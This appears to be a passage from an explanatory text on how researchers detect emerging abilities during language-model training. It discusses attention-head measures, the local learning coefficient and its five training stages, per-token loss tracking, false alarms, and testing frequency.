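Measures of particular attention heads can give an earlier warning, as the previous-token head did for induction. To develop such a measure, researchers usually have to work out which parts of a finished model perform a task, and how, then look for those parts in earlier checkpoints. Finding out what to measure can require a separate research project, even when the measurement itself takes little compute.

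Nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers chose the measure after they knew when the ability had appeared. Howe's tests on new runs are an exception, but they cover only induction.

Internal measures can suggest an ability that isn't there or miss one that is. A part may form because it is useful for something else, as in Howe's trap language. The ability may also develop without the expected part, or through many small changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads and only their combined effect was sharp, so tracking one of those heads would have shown no transition. A part that has formed also may not last. In the Pythia model with 70 million weights, Howe's induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

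### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient does not require anyone to choose an ability or a head in advance. It measures how freely a model's weights can change without raising the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of a minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and c and m are constants that matter less here. If the loss curves upwards like a bowl in all d directions, λ is d/2. Directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss make λ smaller. In the two-factor model from earlier, with L = ½(1 − ab)², the loss stays at zero as long as ab = 1, so λ near a = b = 1 is ½ instead of 1, even though the model has two weights. A higher coefficient means the loss depends on more details of the weights, so researchers also use it as a measure of complexity.

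Nobody can compute this volume directly for a language model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ by letting the weights wander at random near each checkpoint while a pull towards low loss and towards the checkpoint kept them close. Their estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

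where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. If small random changes hardly raise the loss, the estimate is low.

They computed this estimate throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights and no feedforward layers. They marked a boundary wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, which divided training into five stages.

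| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and later tokens became easier to predict |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

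LM3 and LM4 are both part of the induction circuit's formation, which appears in the aggregate loss as a single bump at most. The coefficient distinguishes the two stages. It fell during LM3, as if the model had become simpler while it was building a new mechanism, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

The match between the stages and the model's abilities is promising but not conclusive. Hoogland and colleagues first divided the training run into stages, then looked for changes that fitted each one. So much changes early in training that a search like this is likely to find something. They found similar stages with other seeds, which makes it less likely that the boundaries arose by chance, but does not show that the changes they picked out were the most important ones in each stage.

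The coefficient also takes more computation than the other measures, because every estimate requires many extra steps of random sampling. Researchers have to tune how far this sampling may move the weights from the checkpoint. In theory, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint in the middle of training is not at one. But Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates if the pull towards the checkpoint is strong enough.

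The local learning coefficient can miss small changes. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce separate stages. Even in their small model, the heads that would become the induction circuit started to work together during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions, and the coefficient did not show a separate stage for it. A boundary between stages also does not show what changed. Because a plateau in the curve is easiest to recognise after it has ended, the method has so far been better for dividing finished runs into stages than for predicting changes.

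### Abilities that nobody is testing for

Unexpected abilities are difficult to detect during training because researchers have no prepared group of tokens to track and no known circuit to look for. If no earlier model had the ability, they also don't know the loss at which it might appear. Du and colleagues caution that lower losses may not bring further tipping points, so a model whose loss falls below the previous record might gain new abilities or only improve at old ones.

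One partial solution is to keep the loss for each token as well as the average. If an unexpected ability lowered the loss by 3 nats on 1,000 tokens of a million-token test text, the mean would fall by only 0.003 nats, but those tokens would stand out in a list of the largest lasting drops. Researchers could then read them in context and look for something they have in common. POLCA makes a similar search along separate directions in the weights. Both methods work only if the ability helps predict something in the test text.

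A search this broad also produces false alarms. Monitoring 10,000 groups of tokens at 100 checkpoints requires a million comparisons, so a rule that goes off by chance once in 1,000 comparisons would give about 1,000 false alarms. Requiring a drop to persist would remove many of them but would also delay the warning.

Howe's experiments with grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to generalise, give another reason for caution about general-purpose alarms. One measure that required no knowledge of the task seemed at first to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test with rules fixed in advance, it raised false alarms in networks that never learned to generalise. It had mostly been detecting a change Howe had made to the training procedure. A developer with a single large training run would struggle to discover such a mistake, having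 no comparison runs in which the ability could not develop. Howe suggests building a collection of these runs by removing the data or the part of the architecture that an ability needs, but that too requires knowing which ability to block.

Developers therefore still have to test checkpoints directly for a wide range of abilities, even when the loss curve looks smooth. The level of the loss can help them decide when to test most intensively, for example as a model approaches the lowest loss of any earlier model trained on similar data. They can also test for abilities that a model is close to gaining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes fine-tuning small models on a task so that the ability appears earlier than it otherwise would. Researchers used the effect of different amounts of fine-tuning to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as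 much computation.

How often they test also matters. If Howe's proportional rule held for another ability, its warning sign would appear about 84% of the way through the training needed to reach that ability. Testing after every 10% increase in training would always detect the sign before the ability appeared, while testing only after every doubling would do so about a quarter of the time.
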